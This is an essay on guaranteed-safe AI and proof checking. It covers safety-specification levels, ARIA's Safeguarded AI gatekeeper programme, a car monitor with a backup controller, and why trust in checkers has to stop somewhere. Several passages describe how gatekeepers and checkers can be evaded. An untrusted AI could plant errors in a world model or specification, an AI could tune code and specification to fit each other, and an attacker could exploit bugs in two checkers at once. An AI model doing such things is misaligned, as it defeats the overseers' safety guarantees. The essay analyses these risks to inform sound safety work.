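Up to Level 3, confidence in the world model comes from tests and expert judgement. Level 4 adds a proof, which assumes the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no assumptions about the world, but few useful specifications hold in every possible world, including those where brakes fail at random. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its own sensors and a less rigorous one of the people around it.

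| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal rules in which neural networks interpret some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules that an AI assembled from parts, all audited by people |
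| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want |

From Level 3 up, the rules are formal, and a verifier can prove that a system follows them. It cannot prove at any level that the rules are the right ones, because that proof would need a second formal statement of what people want.

| Level | Verifier | What it yields |
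|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to randomised variations on a template | Evidence |
| 4–5 | Automated searches for failures, from outside the system or using its internal states | Evidence |
| 6–7 | Searches that would cover every case if they ran forever | A guarantee in the limit, but only evidence at any given time |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much is still unchecked | A quantitative bound after finite time |
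| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A proof |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read | A proof |

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees require Level 8 or above. The fuzzing that found bugs around lean-zip would count as Level 4 or 5, and a Farkas certificate as Level 9. A high level in one component does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a Level 10 proof about a Level 1 simulator establishes only how the AI behaves in that simulator.

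### Letting an untrusted AI write the proof

Formal proofs have traditionally taken years of expert work, so the proposal depends on AI doing most of it. As with proof-carrying code, people need to trust the checker but not the AI that wrote the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, though the 2026 bugs in Lean and Rocq show that checkers can fail.

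The paper also suggests limiting what the proof-writing AI knows. It would see only mathematics and computer science, and its only action would be to add proved facts to a library. One model would translate informal mathematics into formal statements, another would try to prove them, and their successes would become training data for both. Such an AI would have little knowledge of the outside world and no practice in influencing it. Developers have not waited for such a specialised system, and general-purpose models such as Claude were among those that wrote the largest proofs of 2026.

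Certificates could also help parties that distrust one another. Two rival countries could agree on a specification and each check the same certificate with its own checker. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which depended partly on each side being able to verify what the other was doing. A regulator could also challenge a stated assumption without examining the AI.

These benefits apply only to the proof. If the same untrusted AI writes the world model or the specification, it can introduce a convenient error there and then produce a valid proof about an inaccurate model or the wrong property.

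### Provably safe systems

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, made a more demanding proposal in 2023, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general, human-level abilities. The 2024 paper is more cautious. It recommends a range of methods, including tests, and accepts bounds on the probability of harm where a full proof is not feasible.

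Tegmark and Omohundro want the proofs to extend down to the hardware. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips, so a proof about software alone is not enough. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. They would then combine these into larger systems, whose proofs would build on those of the parts. Tampering would have to be detectable, and a sensor might respond by erasing its secret keys.

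Under the plan, engineers would also replace neural networks, where possible, with ordinary programs that do the same job and are easier to verify. An AI could write such a program from scratch, or researchers could extract it from a trained network by working out what algorithm the network had learned.

World models would be simplifications of physics with a proof of soundness, as in Level 4. Physics is incomplete, but its best theories appear to be completely accurate under ordinary conditions, so the specification would also require the system to stay within those conditions. The main difficulty is the enormous amount of computation. Researchers would have to build the models in layers, as science does when it describes a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

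Some parts of the plan require much less modelling. Examples include AI chips that work only in a certain place or stop after a certain date, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a fixed list doesn't require a model of the human body. But it could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed, and a proof that ruled those out too would require a great deal of biology.

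### How model error limits the guarantee

Suppose a verifier proves that harm has a probability of at most one in a million, provided that the world model is adequate, and that we are 99% confident that it is. In the worst case, an inadequate model makes harm certain. The overall probability of harm is then at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099,

or about 1%. Nearly all of this comes from doubt about the model. Improving the proved bound to one in a billion would still leave about 1%, whereas raising confidence in the model to 99.9% would reduce the total to about 0.1%. To get the total down to one in 100,000, we could accept only about nine chances in a million that the model is inadequate.

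The worst case may be too pessimistic. If an inadequate model led to harm only one time in 100, the total risk of harm would be about 0.01%. But the one-in-100 figure is another estimate that no checker can confirm, and it may be too optimistic if the AI searches through many plans for one that passes, since the search can favour plans that look safe only because of the model's mistakes.

Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a plan that provably meets its specification in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the plan meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

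(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and a controller takes ten steps a second, the formula guarantees 99% after 17 minutes, but only 37% after 28 hours.

The paper therefore suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Shorter periods make the proofs easier, but they reduce the danger from model error only if someone uses new observations to check or correct the model, because a new proof that uses the same model will contain the same errors.

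### A car with a monitor and a backup

Dalrymple and colleagues use a self-driving car as one of their examples. Here is a simplified version, in which a neural network drives and the specification requires the car never to hit a stationary obstacle ahead. The world model assumes that

- the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second,
- the engine speeds it up by at most 3 metres per second every second, and
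- the distance sensor is wrong by at most 1 metre.

The backup controller simply applies full braking. From a speed of v metres per second, the car then stops within v²/10 metres.

Ten times a second, the network proposes an action for the next tenth of a second. A monitor allows the action only if the car could still stop in time after taking it. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the sensor reads 50 metres, and the network proposes full acceleration.

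1. The obstacle is at least 49 metres away, given the possible sensor error.
2. In a tenth of a second, the car would travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second.
3. Stopping from that speed would take up to 20.3²/10 = 41.2 metres.
4. The total is 43.2 metres, which is less than 49, so the monitor allows the proposal.

If the sensor had read 44 metres, the obstacle might be only 43 metres away. The monitor would then reject the proposal and the backup would brake, which takes at most 40 metres from the current speed.

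The proof assumes that the car starts far enough away to stop. At each step, either the monitor allows an action after which the car can still stop, or the backup brakes while there is still room. The car can therefore always stop in time. Engineers call a quantity such as "distance minus stopping distance" a *barrier function* if they can prove that it never falls below zero.

The proof covers the monitor and the backup but not the network, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without a new proof. It doesn't show that the network drives well, because a car that never moves would also meet the specification.

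On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second. Stopping from 20 metres per second would then take 67 metres, so if the backup started braking 43 metres from the obstacle, the car would hit it at about 43 km/h. This could happen even though the proof is valid, because one of its assumptions would be false.

For this reason, the car also has to monitor whether its observations fit the world model. If the wheels slip during gentle braking, for example, it can slow down before there is an emergency. Dalrymple and colleagues want the backup to have its own world model with weaker assumptions, and a smaller specification that it can still meet outside normal conditions. They also point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. These measures don't help if the car detects the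 problem too late, as with a patch of black ice just in front of the obstacle.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest project to put these ideas into practice that involves the 2024 authors is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds. David Dalrymple launched the programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only with a proof of safety, then to demonstrate it in important industries and so persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

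ARIA cancelled most of the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. It had set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the AI that the gatekeeper needed, but moved the money to the tools instead. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

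The applications part changed next. Its first projects dealt with physical systems. For example, the University of Oxford (2025) announced a project that aimed to give operators of Britain's power grid enough confidence to use groups of learning agents. ARIA let these projects finish but dropped the planned second phase. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original purpose was to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, an assumption ARIA concluded had proved false.

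Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann then set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The tools are still under development. Researchers are designing a common language for world models that can combine computer programs, continuous physical processes and several kinds of uncertainty. In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. Other teams work on software that would let many AI agents build models and proofs in parallel. Ammann describes a database that stores a theorem only after checking its proof. It would also store *neural certificates*, which are trained networks that serve as barrier functions,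 like the one in the car example, when nobody can write one by hand.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals for the cybersecurity work, offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to build and verify critical software. Each eight-week cycle includes six weeks of building, a week in which an independent team attacks the result, and a week of review. By early December, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android phones. The first teams were due to start on 1 September, so by then they could have completed only one cycle.

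The change of subject makes the world model much easier to write, but the guarantee is narrower. ARIA argues that an attack that only sends data to a computer has to work through the computer's code and hardware, whose behaviour engineers can in principle describe completely. A model of the power grid also has to cover weather and people. The narrower guarantee does not cover attacks through deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA cites estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

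### Demonstrations so far

The best evidence from real vehicles predates the proposal. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, engineers put formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, into vehicles such as a manned helicopter. ARIA reports that these systems withstood intense attacks by professional testers. The proofs covered the security of the software, not whether the helicopter would fly safely. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years.

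AI has reduced that effort. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, which contains 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf language models wrote programs with accepted proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Claude's proofs for 123 existing libraries show that models have improved since. In both cases the "world" was a computer, and the benchmark supplied the specifications.

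Physical applications are at an earlier stage. In one of ARIA's first projects, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, the team then built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, identified the most promising uses, and is now working with companies to build and test systems. This work is useful preparation for a world model, but it has not yet produced a proved bound on harm.

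LEANGUARD is the closest thing to a tested gatekeeper for AI agents. On one benchmark, it stopped most direct attacks but also most legitimate work. None of these examples involves a general-purpose AI acting in the physical world under a proved bound on harm.

### Can anyone produce the certificate?

Current methods can't prove much about a large neural network, because verifiers can only handle networks far smaller than frontier models. Some critics doubt that any method could. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof about the network isn't necessary, because the verifier can check each output, such as a program or a plan, before anyone uses it. It can also check a simpler controller, as in the car example.

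This works well for tasks whose outputs have a precise meaning. For example, a model can translate a program from C to Rust and attach a proof that the two versions behave alike, and the proof holds regardless of how the model works internally. The approach works poorly for a chatbot, because the effect of advice depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the verifier would need a model of the reader. Checking outputs also does not reveal the AI's aims. An AI with bad aims could still choose the worst of the permitted actions, and only the specification would limit the damage.

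Proofs may also take too long to find, or requiring them may be too restrictive. The gatekeeper can't distinguish a safe plan without a proof from a dangerous one, so it blocks both. Better AI should find more of the missing proofs, but if the world model leaves too many possibilities open, a safe plan may have no proof.

### Can anyone trust the premises?

Other objections would apply even if every proof were perfect. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the most worrying threats involve physical, biological and social systems too complex to model in enough detail, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong proofs. The world models proposed in the 2024 paper show how large the modelling task is. An AI that diagnoses diseases would need a model of the human body and its environment, and one that designs climate interventions would need a model of the climate.

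Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies to this kind of objection. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. Second, an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, but this one makes them explicit.

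The second reply is the weakest. An attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, but a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might cause. An AI's ability to predict the world may also be contained in a network that nobody can inspect. The paper says it is doubtful that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, and suggests leaving people's behaviour open instead. That works for a car, which can keep its distance from everyone, but if a model puts no limits on what readers do with a chatbot's advice, hardly any advice is provably safe. The third reply is correct, but it doesn't reduce the resulting bound, which is still 1% if the stated uncertainty is 1%.

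Harm is also hard to define. People disagree about borderline cases, and simple substitutes fail when a system optimizes for them. A limit on reported injuries, for example, can be met by discouraging reports. Learning the definition from human choices doesn't remove the problem, because many sets of preferences can explain the same choices.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They also recommend specifying the whole system instead of each part. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise than what makes an image show a pedestrian, which nobody can write down exactly. Another option is a deliberately strict rule that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. These replies are strong when applied to narrow systems. For a general-purpose assistant,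 the paper offers research directions, and a strict enough rule would also prevent much of what makes the assistant useful.

Finally, someone has to read the specification and the world model. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust concentrates in these documents. Part of ARIA's programme therefore develops tools that look for hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples, and show them to a human reviewer. Another part studies how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable, since a clear specification can still reflect only its author's preferences.

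An AI can help with the review by proposing specifications or finding cases where two drafts disagree. People can check a counterexample from an untrusted AI themselves, but they can't check its assurance that it found no problems. Ammann lists as an open question how much of the benefit depends on AI systems being aligned and reliable.

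## Where the chain of checkers stops

The people who review a specification or a world model are checkers too, and nobody has proved them sound. However much of a system is proved correct, the evidence always depends on something the consumer trusts for reasons other than a proof.

### The cases compared

| Case | Property | Object of the proof | Certificate | Checker | Also trusted without proof | Known failure |
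|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | The program follows a memory-safety policy | One program's machine code | A formal proof | A small program in the operating system | The policy, the program that writes the formula, the processor | A checker built for Linux accepted forged proofs |
| Neural network verification | No input in a region gives a forbidden output | The network in exact arithmetic | Multipliers for every case | A program that adds up inequalities | That the deployed network matches the exact one | Networks with proved robustness changed their answers because of rounding |
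| Randomised smoothing | The majority answer stays the same within a radius, with 99.9% confidence | The vote over noisy copies | A count of votes | A rerun of the sampling | The source of randomness | Tampered noise made one radius 81 times too large |
| Proved software (lean-zip) | Decompression restores the original data | The program as Lean's logic describes it | A Lean proof | Lean's kernel | Lean's compiler and runtime, the specification | A heap overflow in the runtime |
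| Proof assistants | A theorem follows from the axioms | A formal statement | A proof term | The kernel | The axioms, the statement | Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture |
| Proofs of inference | A committed model gave this output | The model in whole-number arithmetic | A short cryptographic proof | The consumer's checking program | The circuit, the cryptographic assumptions | A system built from standard parts accepted a false statement |
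| Guaranteed safe AI | Harm is very unlikely | The AI's actions in a world model | A proved bound | A proof checker | The world model, the specification | None in use yet; in the car example, a wet road breaks an assumption |

Each failure was in the checker or in something from the sixth column.

### The regress argument

An obvious remedy for a faulty checker is to prove the checker correct. But something has to check that proof, and it may be faulty as well. The computer scientist McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, asked whether this leads to an infinite regress of verifiers that verify verifiers. The argument runs as follows:

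1. To rely on a certificate, we need a reason to trust the checker that accepted it.
2. If our reason is a proof that the checker is sound, we need another checker for that proof, and a reason to trust it.
3. If a chain of such proofs never ends, or leads back to where it started, it gives us no reason to trust any checker in it.
4. So if we have good reason to rely on any certificate, we trust at least one checker without a proof.

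"Without a proof" does not mean "without a reason". The argument leaves room for any other kind of evidence that a checker works.

Premise 1 is true if it means only that we need to trust the checker on the certificate in front of us, not on every certificate anyone could construct. The Collatz bug, for example, gave little reason to doubt honest mathematicians' proofs. The checker can also be a person. Someone who multiplies Cole's two factors by hand doesn't rely on a program, but still relies on their own arithmetic.

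People can also satisfy premise 2. A reader can see in a minute why a closed loop with an odd number of lines rules out colouring with two colours, and can therefore confirm that a checker for odd loops looks for the right thing. Proofs about practical checkers are far too long for people to check this way. HOL4 had to check the proof about Candle, and Lean's official kernel checked the one about con-leche.

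One of the two situations Premise 3 covers is an endless chain of checkers. Nobody can build one, so this case matters little in practice, but such a chain would also be flawed in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* separates regresses that are themselves objectionable from those that reveal some other flaw in a theory. Some regresses seem harmless. For example, if it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, and so on, but the rain doesn't depend on the later statements. In an endless chain of checkers, each checker depends on the next for all its support, so if none has any support of its own, none has any to pass along.

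The other situation is a circle, such as a checker that accepts a proof of its own soundness. This is inconclusive in principle, because a checker that accepts everything would accept that proof too. McCarthy conceded this but still recommended the exercise, because he thought a verifier's bugs were unlikely to make it wrongly accept such a proof.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a checker has a serious bug. If it has none, its developers will manage to prove it sound, and if it has one, the checker will wrongly accept such a proof one time in five. Once the checker has accepted a proof, the chance of a bug is

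(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2.2%.

If someone planted the bug and made sure that the checker would approve of itself, the 0.2 becomes 1 and the chance stays at 10%. Self-checking is therefore useful against accidents and useless against sabotage. It has worked at least once: Carneiro was using Lean to prove a Lean checker correct when a lemma failed and led him to a bug that made False provable. (Gödel's second theorem limits such proofs, but a checker can still confirm that it follows its own rules.)

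Premise 3 is therefore slightly too strong as stated, since a circular check can add to trust we already have. The conclusion still holds, because the calculation started from a 90% chance that the checker was sound, and that figure had to come from something other than the circular check.

### The sceptics' trilemma

The same three options appear in ancient scepticism. *The Regress Problem* calls them the modes of infinite regress, hypothesis and circularity, which Diogenes Laertius associated with Agrippa and his school. Whenever someone gives a reason for a belief, the sceptic asks for a reason for that reason. The answers go on forever, stop at something the speaker merely assumes, or return to an earlier answer.

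The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* traces three modern theories of knowledge to this argument. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from others. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another as parts of a system, and infinitists accept an endless series of reasons. People who build proof checkers mostly behave like foundationalists, but they also rely somewhat on coherence when they compare the results of several checkers.

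Engineers have an easier problem than philosophers because they can read a checker's code, test it and pay people to attack it, so they don't have to trust it without evidence. Doubts about whether reading and testing can be trusted at all apply equally to the belief that the computer is switched on, so they give no special reason to doubt certificates.

### A checker small enough to read

The usual reply to the regress is that the last checker can be small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* attributes this reply to Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord, who argued in 2007 that a proof checker is a relatively short program and usually easier to verify than the program that searches for proofs. McCarthy had already argued that a verifier is a single program, so a great deal of human work on it is worthwhile if many people will use it.

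The smallest checkers, such as HOL Light's kernel of about 400 lines, are short enough to check by reading. But readers can miss mistakes even in short code. A careful reader thinking of school algebra would have approved the faulty rule about products in BCF's checker for Linux.

The length of the checker can also be misleading, because the checker depends on the code beneath it. HOL Light's kernel relied on OCaml, whose protection of theorems had flaws, and Thompson's compiler shows that even a perfect reading of the source may not be enough. Reading works best as a stopping point when the checker, the language it runs in and the definition of the property are all short, but few systems meet all three conditions.

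### Several independent checkers

If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in 1,000 and their errors are independent, they both accept only one bad proof in a million. But if the second checker accepts a tenth of the bad proofs that the first accepts, they both accept one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many. Separate teams do make the same mistakes, as they did in the test for propositions in Lean's kernel and nanoda. Teams also copy from one another, which is how Lean4Lean got the Collatz bug.

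The calculation is reasonable for honest producers, because their errors have nothing to do with the bugs in the checkers. A dishonest producer can run private copies of both checkers and keep trying. Even someone who generated bad proofs blindly, with the errors fully independent, would find one that fools both checkers within ten million attempts with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 > 99.99%.

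A second checker can reduce the risk from accidents a thousandfold, but it protects much less against an attacker with any skill, who would study both checkers, find a bug in each and write one file that exploits both. If each bug takes ten days to find, the second checker raises the attacker's work from ten days to about 20, plus the time needed to combine the exploits.

An attacker can't always combine two exploits, because one checker may reject the part of the file that exploits a bug in the other. Even so, when Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug, the Lean Language Reference advised anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

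Consumers can also ask for proofs in two different systems. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) describes proving all the theorems of one paper in Lean and then again in HOL Light. The two systems have different logics and libraries, and the author has to state each theorem twice, which gives a second chance to notice a wrong definition. An attacker could still write a separate exploit for each system, so a second proof protects mainly against honest mistakes.

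Rechecking the proof later with a new checker is a better defence. If the producer has to publish the proof, anyone can recheck it with a program written after the attacker's file, and the attacker cannot have tested an exploit against that program. This suits mathematics, where people can usually wait a few months for a theorem to receive more scrutiny. It is less useful for an operating system that has to load or reject a program immediately.

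### Proof as a social process

Some critics thought formal proofs were the wrong basis for trust. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because of what happens after someone proves it. The author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This process exposes mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

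The paper also describes a dispute that mathematicians handled without formal logic. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, had proved contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. A third group then proved the American result in a different way, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

De Millo and colleagues thought nothing similar could happen to proofs about programs. Even a small program can need dozens of pages of tedious formulas, which nobody will explain to a friend or reuse in other work, so people must believe such a proof blindly or not at all. Programs also change constantly, and a proof may not carry over to a version that differs by a single line. They concluded that verification was "bound to fail", and they ruled out fully automatic verifiers.

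Leslie Lamport, a pioneer of the theory of distributed systems, replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that year. He later wrote that the paper had made some excellent observations, but had set a reasonable engineering approach against a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. (He admitted that there were quite a few of those.)

In another reply from 1979, quoted in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009), W. D. Maurer compares verifiers with compilers. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces, because people trust the compiler, and they could come to trust a verifier in the same way. This is a good answer to the central claim that somebody must read every proof, but it raises the question of whether to trust the verifier, which leads back to the regress.

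Asperti and colleagues add that human review also has limits. Referees reviewed Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture for three years and believed it was correct, but they could not check all of it because it relied on so much computation. The journal published a short version and put the code and data online without review. Some theorems that are easy to state may have no proof that a person can survey, and a community that accepts only readable proofs would have to give up those theorems.

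Later events have contradicted the 1979 paper's forecast. Rocq's kernel accepted Claude's proofs about 123 libraries, and nobody has to read those proofs. Writing computer-checked proofs also takes people less work than it used to. Bernstein quotes a 2008 estimate of one week's work per page of textbook mathematics, but wrote computer-checked proofs for four papers in only a few weeks each.

Two of the paper's objections have held up much better. One is that a program's requirement is informal and the program is formal, so some step between them has to be informal. Maurer agreed that a correctness proof has both a formal and an informal step, and that neither is valid without the other. This informal step is at issue in the 2026 disputes about Lean theorems that don't mean what readers assume.

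The other objection is that a proof is valuable only if the program and its specification were derived independently. De Millo and colleagues worried about programmers who adjust each to fit the other after a failure. An AI agent that writes the code, the specification and the proof can do this within minutes, and a checker cannot detect it.

Social processes therefore still matter, but they serve a different purpose. Bernstein cites de Bruijn's remark that referees with a computer-checked proof "need not bother about correctness" and can judge whether a paper is new and interesting. But they still have to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. Bernstein made this easier in one case by describing a rearrangement of the numbers below n with HOL Light's ordinary functions, instead of adding a definition that readers would have to examine.

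### Long public use

Use by a large community is also evidence about a checker. If thousands of people have used a kernel for years without meeting a false theorem, common kinds of proof written in good faith probably don't trigger its bugs. But this record is weak evidence about unusual input. People used Lean's kernel heavily before 2026, when AI models found several ways to prove False within a few months.

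Paulson (2025) explains in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* why experience with software generalises poorly. An experienced driver can try a car briefly and predict how it will handle a steep hill. A computer system is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

A deliberate search that finds no bugs in a kernel is better evidence of its soundness than years of ordinary use, provided the searchers are capable and would report what they find. If strong AI models attack a kernel for a month without finding a bug, it deserves more trust against hostile proofs than one that honest users have relied on for a decade. The search has to be repeated, because next year's models may be better at finding bugs and every update to the kernel can add new ones.

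### Fetzer and the physical machine

Even a flawless checker runs on a physical computer. In *Program verification*, the philosopher Fetzer (1988) based a more radical objection on this fact. Fetzer argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but can learn only from experience what physical events a program will cause when it runs on a machine. Fetzer concluded that completely reliable verification of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

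Fetzer's article provoked many angry letters. The logician Barwise describes the more thoughtful replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young took Fetzer to conclude that people have little to gain and much to lose by seeking guarantees where none are available. They answered that an electronic gate doesn't always behave like the corresponding logical function, but the difference is too small to matter. If such a difference made mathematics useless for computers, it would make physics impossible too. John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed both sides. They thought that supporters of verification had oversold it, and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program will work for a claim to have established that it will.

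Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short counterexample to the claim that verification is always impossible. Verification compares a program with a specification, and if the specification is true whatever happens, every program meets it, including one on a real machine. The proof takes a single step. This refutes the claim, but only with a specification that gives the user no information. Any specification that predicts what a machine will do still needs an assumption about the machine.

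Barwise offers the most useful diagnosis, which is that theorems are about mathematical models, and people often forget the difference between a model and the thing it represents. He calls this the Fallacy of Identification. A proof about a model applies to the real object only as far as the two correspond, and we usually learn how well they do from experience. This is equally true of a bridge or a satellite. Computers are a favourable case, because people designed them to behave like their models. Fetzer later protested, in a heated online exchange, that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. If so, the remaining dispute was mostly about how strong a guarantee the word "verified" implies.

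Fetzer was right that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave, but his pessimism about the benefits of verification doesn't follow. McCarthy listed hardware failure first among the things that can still go wrong with a verified program, then remarked that we would be much better off if it were the usual reason programs fail. A consumer can also reduce this risk by running the checker again on a different kind of machine.

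Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether, and the developers of seL4 clearly don't. Gerwin Klein told him they still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

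Few people can inspect a processor, so trusting hardware often means trusting its manufacturer and, if the computer is rented, the cloud company as well. Very large proofs increase this dependence. Anthropic, for example, supplied the hardware on which Xena's author checked its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. There is no sign that anything was wrong, but a sceptic would want to repeat the check elsewhere. Faster checkers let more people do so on their own machines.

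### Moving trust to a better place

If some trust always remains, a certificate is worth having only when it moves that trust to something better. Imagine a consumer who installs programs from 1,000 producers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of supplying a harmful one. Without certificates, the chance that at least one program is harmful is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that every program needs a proof of safety, and that the checker has a 1% chance of containing a bug that a producer could exploit. If the policy covers every kind of harm that matters, the consumer's overall risk is at most 1%. The consumer also has to examine only the checker instead of 1,000 programs, and the checker stays the same when producers release new versions. If someone finds a bug in the checker, the consumer can fix it and recheck all the stored certificates.

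This arrangement concentrates the remaining risk in the shared checker. A bug in the checker can expose all its users at once, whereas a dishonest producer harms only its own customers. A popular checker is also a more valuable target for attackers, so it needs far more scrutiny than any single program it checks.

Trusting the checker is better than trusting the things it replaces because it is smaller, changes less often, and comes from someone other than the producer. A world model may have none of these advantages. McCarthy's example is a program that tells pilots when to land. One specification concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, such as clearing an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the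 sensors, the radio, whether pilots obey, and whether all aircraft use the system.

If we prove the first specification, we have to trust a short rule and a checker instead of the program. If we prove the second, we also have to trust a theory of pilots and aircraft, which may be much larger than the program. Barwise thought modelling the solar system would be "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users and their surroundings. Doubt about such a model can easily outweigh any bound that the proof establishes.

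The proof can still be useful because it rules out mistakes in the program's reasoning and, after an accident, gives investigators a list of assumptions to compare with what happened. If many systems share one world model, as controllers on the same power grid might, experts can justify the time to examine it closely and correct it as measurements come in. The self-driving car's model had only three assumptions, about the brakes, engine and distance sensor, and engineers can test each on a track.

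The trade is poor when the model is long, serves a single system and comes from the same AI that wrote the plan. The consumer then has to trust the producer's description of the world instead of its plan, and the description may be harder to check.
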